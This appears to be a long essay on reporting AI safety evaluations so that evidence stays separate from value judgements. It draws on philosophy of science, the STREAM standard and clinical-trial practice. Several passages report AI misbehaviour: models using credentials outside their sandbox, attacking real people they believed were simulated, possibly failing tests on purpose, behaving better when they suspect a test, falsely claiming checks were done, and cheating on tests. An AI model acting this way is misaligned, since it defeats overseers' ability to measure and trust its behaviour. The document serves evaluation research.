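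*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) accepted much of this reasoning but rejected the assumption that scientists must give plain answers. They can give a range when the data are ambiguous, show the results under each plausible model, or say what follows from a given assumption. For the break-in test, a laboratory could write, "After two days of elicitation, 0 of 60 attempts succeeded if the model had to copy the file, and 1 of 60 if getting in was enough." The grader then doesn't have to choose between the two rules, and the finding includes the elicitation time.

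Douglas answered this in a later book, which Betz quotes, by arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to decide that it is accurate enough. Betz replied that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. He took his model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each.

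Betz is right that some claims are certain enough for everyone to use, but a claim becomes less useful as it is hedged to make it more certain. "We do not know what two more weeks of elicitation would have shown" is almost certainly true, but it does little to help someone decide whether to release the model. A laboratory has to decide how much to hedge, and the right amount depends on what readers lose from a false statement and from an uninformative one. Courts require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and Betz's standard of certainty needs the same kind of justification.

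Testers also cannot report the results for every combination of choices. Ten disputed choices with three options each would produce 59,049 sets of results, so the testers must decide which ones readers see. Betz acknowledged that scientists may lack the resources to identify and vary every uncertainty, but he saw this as a practical obstacle to an ideal still worth approaching.

His argument also does not address the objection that some words describe and evaluate at the same time. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that "intelligence" is such a word, and that AI benchmarks therefore convey approval as well as facts. "Deception" and "sabotage" raise the same problem in safety tests. A laboratory that counts deceptive answers has to decide which false statements are deceptive. It can avoid much of this problem by describing the behaviour, for example by reporting that in 4 of 60 runs the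 model said it had performed a check that it had not performed.

### Choosing a scale

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which scientists must report their results. An adviser's beliefs may not fit the scale she has to use, so she has to convert them. Suppose a laboratory calls a risk "very low" below 1% and "low" from 1% to 5%, and its tester thinks the risk is between 0.5% and 3%. Neither label fits, because her range spans both. If she thinks false reassurance would be worse than needless alarm, she has a reason to choose "low".

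Betz could reply that she should publish the range, which is good advice for a written report but doesn't help if a policy or a summary table requires one label. Even a scale with a long history can be hard to interpret. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihoods in those reports don't all mean the same thing, since some are not the frequencies of classical statistics and others are not degrees of belief. When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, readers could tell which way its estimate had moved but not how far.

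### Risk assessment and risk management

Government agencies have tried to build the separation into their procedures, partly because political appointees can reinterpret evidence to suit a policy. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, describes how EPA staff had recommended action on formaldehyde before the Reagan administration arrived in the early 1980s, and how new staff then reassessed the hazard data. The new staff removed the highest risk estimates, played down studies that had found cancer in rats and emphasised human studies that had not.

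In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that agencies clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Assessors work out whether a substance is harmful, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is. Managers decide what to do, taking account of costs, law and politics. In AI evaluation, assessors would stop at estimating the risk and leave the safety verdict to managers.

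The council knew that assessment involves judgement. It wanted agencies to write guidelines in advance for choices the data could not settle, so that staff could not pick whichever assumption suited the case. A single assumption can greatly affect the outcome. Douglas reports that countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which assumed that any dose carries some risk.

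A drawback of the distinction was that assessors who worked apart from decision-makers could produce careful answers to questions that no decision-maker had asked. In 2009 the council kept the distinction but recommended that both groups begin by agreeing on the available options and on what they would need to know to choose between them. *Practical Values and Uncertainty* similarly argues that, for regulation in general, good data and methods are not enough unless regulators also decide whether too much or too little regulation would be the more acceptable error.

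The break-in test could easily measure the wrong thing. An executive who mainly worries that the model would speed up skilled attackers would learn more from an uplift trial. Asking her beforehand what worries her brings her values into the design of the test, but it need not let her influence the result.

### When evidence is scarce

People can also present a dispute about values as a dispute about methods. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that a well-connected interest group can nearly always find a qualified expert to call for a different method or more data. According to *Prediction, Explanation, and Dioxin Biochemistry*, demands for an explanation of how dioxin causes cancer interfered with the use of predictions that scientists already had. Requiring an explanation of why an AI model misbehaved before restricting it could have the same effect.

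*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, made nine successful flights before it exploded. AI companies also fund and carry out much of the research that regulators would rely on.

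Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This comparison is the weakest part of their case, since a company can ask for more evidence in bad faith and still be right that the existing evidence is thin. Their point about missing evidence is stronger. If a model stays on the market until someone demonstrates harm, a shortage of evidence favours its developer, whatever the true risk.

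Others worry about the harm of acting on a mistaken forecast. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Without some such standard, a government could ban a useful technology because of a purely speculative risk.

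The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing restrictions on what developers may do with their systems. But they object to postponing rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register advanced models, report incidents and have independent experts assess risks, because these rules would produce the missing evidence. They consider the burden light and note that leading developers have already promised to do some of these things. A critic might consider the burden heavier, but the two sides can debate that without waiting for better evidence about AI risk.

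Philosophers disagree about whether scientific advisers should keep one high standard of evidence for everything or vary it from case to case. But neither side can choose its standard from the evidence alone. Ahmad Elabbar, writing about scientific assessments for policy, notes that philosophers generally agree on this.

### A matter of degree

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends a limited version of Jeffrey's view, in which scientists can leave value judgements to decision-makers when their choices of method add little uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the results. The result "0 of 60 attempts succeeded" meets these conditions well if the scoring rule is clear and the testers publish it along with the test conditions. An estimate that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar break-in meets them much less well, because it depends on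 many debatable choices about elicitation and attackers, and the company that publishes it usually wants to release the model.

A report can at least state the value judgements that remain in it. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers identify value judgements as separate premises. Rudner also thought that scientists would become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make, and he warned against making them unconsciously. Betz notes that Douglas, too, favours stating which conclusions follow from which values. People who disagree about whether science can be free of values can therefore recommend much the same kind of report.

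For the break-in test, the laboratory would say that it stopped eliciting after two days because of the release date, and that it counted only attempts in which the model copied the file. It would also disclose that it chose 60 attempts knowing they would probably miss a 1% success rate. A reviewer who would have chosen differently could then ask for the 300-attempt version, or for the transcript in which the model got in but left without the file.

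## What an evaluation record must contain

A reviewer can't ask for the transcript in which the model entered the network but left without the file unless she knows it exists. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a standard, STREAM, that sets out what a reader needs to know about chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria for the reports that laboratories publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and cite CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent.

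### Minimum and full credit

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point, or full credit, for meeting a stricter one. For example, it must at least state which version of the model the testers used and whether the laboratory released that same version. If the laboratory released a different one, full credit also requires an estimate of how much the two differ in ability. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on every criterion that applies, but they kept the half points to recognise honest, incomplete efforts. The information has to be in the report itself. If a test's designers published human scores elsewhere and the laboratory leaves them out, the report gets no credit for them.

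Some details could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. A laboratory can withhold these without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them (an attestation).

There is less agreement about how much of the reasoning should be public. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information into three tiers: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. By default, it makes high-level findings public but keeps detailed interpretation within trusted networks, though the tier can change with the results. Under that default, outsiders would see a laboratory's conclusions but not enough of its reasoning to find where they disagree.

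STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A laboratory could get full marks for accurately reporting a badly designed test and still judge the risk poorly. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe. This limit makes STREAM more useful to reviewers with different tolerances for risk, because they can all agree that a report has left out, for example, the number of attempts.

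### What readers cannot infer when details are missing

STREAM starts with threat relevance. A report must state which ability each test measures and which threat model it informs, and give an example question with an answer. Without this information, readers cannot tell which harm a score relates to. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a private 33-question test in the report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The report called it "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. An example question with the dangerous parts removed would have made this clear.

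The criteria on test construction and grading cover the number of questions, the form of the answers, the source of the answer key and the work of the graders. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether equal scores mean equal ability. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI did state the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method at the time, but Reed and colleagues point out that readers may not see why such a choice matters unless the report explains it.

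An elicitation record must include the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits that the testers used. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the model was unable to do a task, refused to do it, or was tested with too little effort. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. If Anthropic had not said that the safeguards were disabled, readers could have attributed the gap to refusals. A version number alone may not show which safeguards were active, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards.

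The performance criteria require suitable summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty, and either results under other test conditions or a statement that the laboratory did not try any. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. With extra software support, higher limits and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. A reader who saw only the 47.3% average could not infer what a persistent attacker might get out of the model.

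A score also needs a baseline, usually the performance of human experts. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favours the model.

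If a laboratory has no human baseline, it must explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model with its rivals is easy, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while all of them become more dangerous.

### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

The remaining criteria, on interpretation, cover the laboratory's conclusions and the evidence for them, its forecast of how performance will improve over the next few months, and how long its staff had to study the results before release. Without knowing how long staff had, a reader cannot tell whether they had time to investigate anything odd. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have allowed only hours or days.

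A report must also explain whether any score on a test would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability being tested. To get full credit, it must give the range of such scores and state whether the AI laboratory chose that range before running the test. In another of the standard's invented examples, an AI laboratory decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would rule out expert-level skill at fixing problems in laboratory experiments. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work. A reader who did not know this might take a score of 75% as proof of danger.

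These ranges are rough statements about likelihood ratios. The laboratory believes a model with expert-level skill would very rarely score below 60%, so a score below 60% has a ratio far below 1. A score just above 60% has a ratio only slightly above 1. A reviewer who thinks a skilled model might deliberately underperform can reject the first ratio and keep the second.

Falsification conditions state what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion. In the standard's example, a laboratory tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

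Unless the laboratory registers such conditions in advance, a reader cannot tell whether any result would have changed its conclusion. A laboratory under commercial pressure could explain away each bad result. It may still change its interpretation if it learns something new, but it should acknowledge the change. Choosing a threshold of 30 points instead of 20 is still a value judgement, but registering the conditions stops the laboratory from quietly making that choice after seeing the score.

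STREAM also requires a report to state whether its authors had notable disagreements or doubts. In the example given, three of the eight members of a safety team object to a "Medium Risk" rating. One worries more about what happened during a trial with novices than about its numerical results, and wants a higher rating as a precaution. Another doubts that the attempts to defeat the safeguards were thorough enough, and asks for four to six more weeks. The third thinks users will soon find ways to get more out of the model.

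More testing could answer the second objection, and later events will show whether the third was right, but the first may partly reflect how much risk that person will accept. STREAM has a gap here, because none of its 28 criteria requires the laboratory to state its acceptance threshold.

### How laboratories' reports have scored

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, then all three settled the differences, occasionally by majority vote. They invited the companies to comment before finalising the scores.

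Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. This tally makes the reports look better than they were, because it combines the best parts of each. The best-reported test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The corresponding figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete falsification conditions.

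The three companies were already among the most open about these tests, so a wider sample would probably have scored lower. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and can't show whether the standard has changed the companies' reporting.

McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly straightforward to extend STREAM to cybersecurity or to AI systems that improve themselves. Much of it already fits the break-in test, because its criteria for multi-step tests cover the tools, the test environment and the rule for success. A record of an uplift trial also needs to describe how the trial differed from a real attack, so that readers can judge how far the result applies. For example, participants might make a harmless substance in place of a dangerous one, or have days when a real attacker would have months. STREAM includes only preliminary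 advice on such trials.

General guidance covers some of the same points in less detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state which uses of a model their evaluation is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to give the model to a few vetted customers could then see whether the evaluation was meant to inform that decision.

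### Records that software can read

A reader can check one report by hand, but comparing hundreds of results is much easier if software can read them. Inspect, a program for running evaluations from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, writes a log of each evaluation. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the log includes the task, model, settings, software versions, overall scores and a trace of each attempt. These items make up most of what a record of the break-in test must contain.

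Other programs use different formats, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same test of general knowledge because they used different evaluation software. Batzner and colleagues created a common format called Every Eval Ever, and tools that convert logs from Inspect and two other programs into it.

In this format, one file records the model, the settings, the scores, how to read them, who ran the evaluation and whether they worked for the model's developer. An optional second file contains the individual attempts. The first file can include a checksum, a short code calculated from the second file's contents that changes if anyone edits that file. Nobody can alter a record once the project accepts it, and contributors publish corrections separately. The collection can therefore keep both LLaMA scores and show why they differ.

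Records of individual attempts can reveal mistakes that a total would hide. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests of a model called Pythia, they found that its official answers on one reasoning test were blank and had scored zero. Their own run produced real answers and low but nonzero scores. In the break-in test, "0 of 60" could mean that the model's commands never reached the practice network, which a reviewer could find out from the transcripts.

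Details that nobody wrote down will be missing from the record, whatever its format. Batzner and colleagues had gathered more than 200,000 results by May 2026 and found 31 reporting formats among them. Averaged across those formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and only 30% included the sample size needed to judge uncertainty. Most of the results came from academic papers and public rankings of models, so these figures are weak evidence about laboratories' own safety tests.

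Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these include the computing power and data that the evaluators had, and any independent review of their work. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal, combines information about the test, the model and the results in one record, and adds four signals to help readers interpret it. The aim is to let readers trace a broad claim back to its evidence and notice what a report omits.

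Every Eval Ever has no main field for an interpretation or a verdict, and contributors cannot add main fields. This keeps the evidence separate, but the laboratory still needs a place to record its interpretation.

### A sample record

One solution is to put each interpretation in its own file, signed by the person who holds it. For the break-in test, a short record might look like this:

```
record: break-in-test-01
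tested_by: the developer's own staff
model: Model X, same version as released
safeguards: refusal training on, blocking software off
question: can the model break into a company alone?
task: enter a practice network and copy a target file
limits: 8 hours and 50 million tokens per attempt
elicitation: 2 days, stopped because of the release date
scoring: software, with every transcript checked by staff
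results:
  attempts: 60
  copied_the_file: 0
  entered_without_copying: 1   (attempt 41)
  refused: 0
  mentioned_a_possible_test: 22
transcripts: attempts-01     (checksum 7f3a)
```

Reviewers 1 and 4 from the earlier example then add their own files. Each cites the record's checksum, so a reader can confirm that both worked from the same version.

```
interpretation_of: break-in-test-01   (checksum 91c2)
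signed: Reviewer 1
claim: the model cannot reliably do this on its own
chance_of_no_copied_files:
  if_dangerous: 0.10
  if_harmless: 0.95
assumes: the model was trying
would_revise_if: it copies the file once in 60 new attempts
```

```
interpretation_of: break-in-test-01   (checksum 91c2)
signed: Reviewer 4
claim: the model may have failed on purpose
chance_of_no_copied_files:
  if_dangerous: 0.50
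  if_harmless: 0.95
assumes: some dangerous models would recognise this test
would_revise_if: it also fails when it does not suspect a test
```

The two reviewers disagree about whether one number should be 0.10 or 0.50, and the last line of each file describes evidence that could bring them closer to agreement. A single success in 60 new attempts would raise Reviewer 1's probability of danger from 0.55% to about 2.6%, above her 1% threshold. Neither file contains a verdict, so Reviewer 2 could sign the same interpretation as Reviewer 1 and still refuse the release.

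A signature makes a named person responsible for the claim, whereas nobody is named as responsible when an unsigned summary says "The model does not pose a significant risk." It also lets an outside reviewer add her own interpretation without asking the laboratory to change its document.

### What alignment tests need in addition

STREAM's criteria mostly suit tests in which the model tries to get the right answer. An alignment test instead measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, usually in staged scenarios. Readers need further details to interpret that rate.

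An evaluation record must first state the number of scenarios. A rate of 3.1% could mean 1 scenario in 32 or 31 in 1,000. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 16% in the first case and about 2% to 4% in the second. The record should also distinguish scenarios from repetitions. If testers run ten scenarios 100 times each, they have 1,000 transcripts but may have learned about only ten situations. The record should describe the scenarios too. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, for instance, describes simulations of a model working inside an AI company, and good behaviour there may not carry over to a customer's computer.

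Readers also need to know how reliable the grader is, particularly when it is another AI model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios, and the grader correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 2% of the scenarios without misbehavior. The measured rate would be 4.6%, and about four in ten flags would be wrong. If the true rate were 39%, the same grader would produce a measured rate of 36%, and only about 3% of the flags would be wrong.

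STREAM covers how well an automated grader agrees with human experts, but overall agreement is a poor guide when misbehaviour is rare. If misbehaviour occurred in 3% of cases, a grader that never flagged anything would still agree with a perfect human grader 97% of the time. The record should therefore give the rates of missed cases and false accusations separately. When AISI counted attempts to cheat on its tests, it checked its automated monitor against cases that people had identified. Because the monitor could still miss some attempts, AISI presented its counts as lower bounds.

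Evaluation awareness is harder to report because "the model knew it was a test" can mean several things. A model might mention the possibility in passing, or it might change its behaviour because of it, which is what Anthropic tries to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity for each transcript, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that test awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

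Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why that model had targeted real people during a cybersecurity test. In replays, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

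### Two readings of the Mythos 5.2 results

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a model. Pogorelec reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as a "lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests". Describing the lower rate as a lower tendency is already an interpretation of the finding. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in a different test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

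Anthropic's training can be read as a success, because the rate fell by more than 90% and a model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Suspicion doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since Mythos 5 often attacked targets it believed were part of a simulation.

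On the other reading, Mythos 5.2 has become better at recognising tests and behaves well when it does. Its rate during real work could then be much higher than 3.1%. Anthropic's measure of awareness rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43%, which gives this reading some support. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

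The 3.1% and the 96% cannot show whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test, because they come from different tests with different scenarios, and AISI used a pre-release version. Even if both had come from one test, they would not be enough. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and misbehaved in 31, its misbehavior rate in the 40 scenarios where it suspected nothing could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 31 cases were among them, to 78%, if all of them were.

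A useful record would count misbehaviour separately for scenarios in which the model suspected a test and those in which it did not. That comparison could still mislead, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also offer the least temptation. Testers could reduce this problem by writing pairs of scenarios that offer the same opportunity to misbehave but differ in how realistic they look, and reporting the misbehaviour rate for each version.

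## What clinical trials separate, and how regulators still disagree

CONSORT, the precedent for STREAM, is one of several sets of rules that help keep a medical trial's evidence separate from the decision about the drug. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. The researchers, and later the people who judge their work, then write a series of documents, settling something in each before starting the next.

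| Document | Main guidance | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and protocol | SPIRIT 2025 | The question, outcomes, sample size and stopping rules, before the first patient joins |
| Statistical analysis plan | ICH E9(R1) | The exact quantity to estimate and how to calculate it, before the researchers learn who received which treatment |
| Clinical study report | ICH E3 | A full account of what the researchers did and observed, before the regulator reviews it |
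| Journal article | CONSORT 2025 | The public account, including any changes to the plan |
| Evidence review | GRADE | How certain the evidence is, before a panel discusses what to do |
| Decision | Evidence to Decision framework, or a regulator's own procedure | The recommendation or approval, and the reasons for it |

The ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. In practice, the order can differ from the table's, because regulators work from the study report and may decide before the journal article appears.

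### From the plan to the published result

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every trial protocol should cover. Under the item on outcomes, researchers testing a blood-pressure drug have to name the measurement, say whether they will analyse its final value or its change, explain how they will combine the patients' results, and say when they will take the reading. Without these details, two options for each of the first three choices and three possible dates would give them 24 results to choose from. If the drug did nothing and the results were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Real results would tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance, but it would still be well above the 5% that a reader would assume.

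Researchers must also explain how they chose the sample size and state who will see the results while the trial is running, who can stop it early, and what authority the sponsor has over the analysis and reporting. Funders, ethics committees, regulators and journals all rely on the protocol, as *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out, but they use it to make different decisions.

A trial can have a well-defined outcome and still leave its question unclear. ICH E9(R1), adopted in 2019, therefore has researchers define an "estimand", the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure, and how to handle events that affect whether the outcome can be measured or how it is interpreted, such as a patient stopping the drug.

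Suppose 100 patients start taking an antidepressant. Eighty keep taking it, and 52 of those improve. The other 20 stop because of nausea and switch to a different drug, and 6 of those improve. The response rate is 58% if the researchers count everyone who improved, whichever drug they ended up taking. It is 52% if they count stopping as a failure. It is 65% if they estimate what would have happened had nobody stopped, assuming the 20 would have done as well as the 80. Each figure is a correct answer to a different question, so a company that chose its question after seeing the data could choose the one that gives 65%. An AI laboratory has the same choice when a model refuses some of its tasks.

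A company sends the regulator a clinical study report. Under ICH E3 (1995), the report includes the protocol and its amendments, the statistical methods, departures from the plan and listings of individual patients' results. The company's overall conclusions come separately, after the efficacy and safety sections, so the regulator can reject the conclusions and still use the rest.

Most doctors see only the journal article. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items the article should include. One requires researchers to report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, including any outcome or analysis they had not planned. CONSORT doesn't forbid such changes, since there are often good reasons for them. The 2025 version added items on data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest and how researchers looked for harms.

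### Results as filed and as published

Drug companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a drug, but they don't have to publish them all in journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for the matching journal articles.

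The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published with results that agreed with the FDA's judgment. In the journals, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

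This is strong evidence that selective reporting distorted the literature, because it compares two accounts of the same trials. It does not show whether companies failed to submit the negative trials or journals rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, US law required companies to register trials and report the results. The share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half. Since this is a before-and-after comparison of a few drugs, it cannot show that the laws caused the improvement. Some negative trials also still went unpublished. The FDA had two positive and five negative trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, but only the two positive ones appeared in journals.

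Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened when researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

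Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study design cannot show cause.

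The paper's best evidence for registration comes from the later group. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials could have reported a success, not far from the 57% that did before 2000.

A registered outcome only restrains researchers if someone checks it against the article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in 2015 by five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. *COMPare* counted any declared change as correct, so the discrepancies it found were failures to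 tell the reader about a change.

They found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter it received, replying that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *JAMA* also rejected every letter. The audit measures how often articles departed from their plans, not how many conclusions were wrong as a result. Each trial took one to seven hours to check, which helps explain why editors and reviewers had missed so much.

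A Cochrane review that Hopewell and colleagues cite combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and found that journals endorsing CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than other journals did. This is consistent with the results above, because reporting can be more complete than in other journals and still be poor. The review can't show that CONSORT caused the better reporting either, because the journals chose whether to endorse it, and those that did may have had more careful editors to begin with.

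The evidence for publishing what was planned and what was found is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular checklist makes people do it. The antidepressant study is the most worrying precedent for AI evaluations, because outsiders could see the missing trials only through the FDA's files, and no regulator holds a comparable file of every safety test an AI laboratory runs.

### Rating evidence apart from recommendations

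After trials are published, guideline panels combine their results and recommend what doctors should do. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which keeps the rating of the evidence separate from the recommendation. Panels rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They also recommend for or against a treatment, and grade that recommendation as strong or conditional.

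Reviewers start by rating evidence from randomised trials as high certainty. They lower the rating if the trials had serious flaws, the results conflict, the estimate is too imprecise, unfavourable trials seem to be missing, or the evidence is indirect, meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those the panel cares about. A reviewer would mark down the evidence from the break-in test for indirectness because the practice network was not a real company.

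The panel then completes an Evidence to Decision framework, a form that lists everything else the recommendation depends on. It includes the size of the benefits and harms, how much patients value each outcome, the costs, the effect on fairness, and whether the treatment is acceptable and feasible. For each item, the panel writes down its judgement and the evidence for it. A reader who rejects the recommendation can find the entry she disagrees with.

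Suppose a review finds, with moderate certainty, that a drug prevents 12 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients who take it. Two panels in different countries adopt the review unchanged.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the evidence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Strokes prevented per 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Serious bleeds caused per 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| How patients compare a stroke with a bleed | Three times as bad | About as bad |
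| Net benefit, measured in bleeds avoided | 26 | 2 |
| Cost and monitoring | Affordable, with a clinic nearby | Expensive, with monthly travel to a city |
| Recommendation | Strong, for the drug | Conditional, against the drug |

Panel A values preventing 12 strokes as much as avoiding 36 bleeds, so it considers the drug clearly worthwhile. Panel B thinks the benefit is too small to justify the cost and travel. Neither panel has misread the evidence, and a larger trial with the same results would not change either recommendation. The panels differ in the same way as Reviewers 1 and 2 in the break-in example, who disagreed only about how much risk to accept.

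A panel can also make a strong recommendation from weak evidence. GRADE's guidance gives the example of a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and is bleeding into the brain. The evidence for reversing the drug's effect is of low certainty, but the patient may die without the reversal, so a panel can reasonably make a strong recommendation for it.
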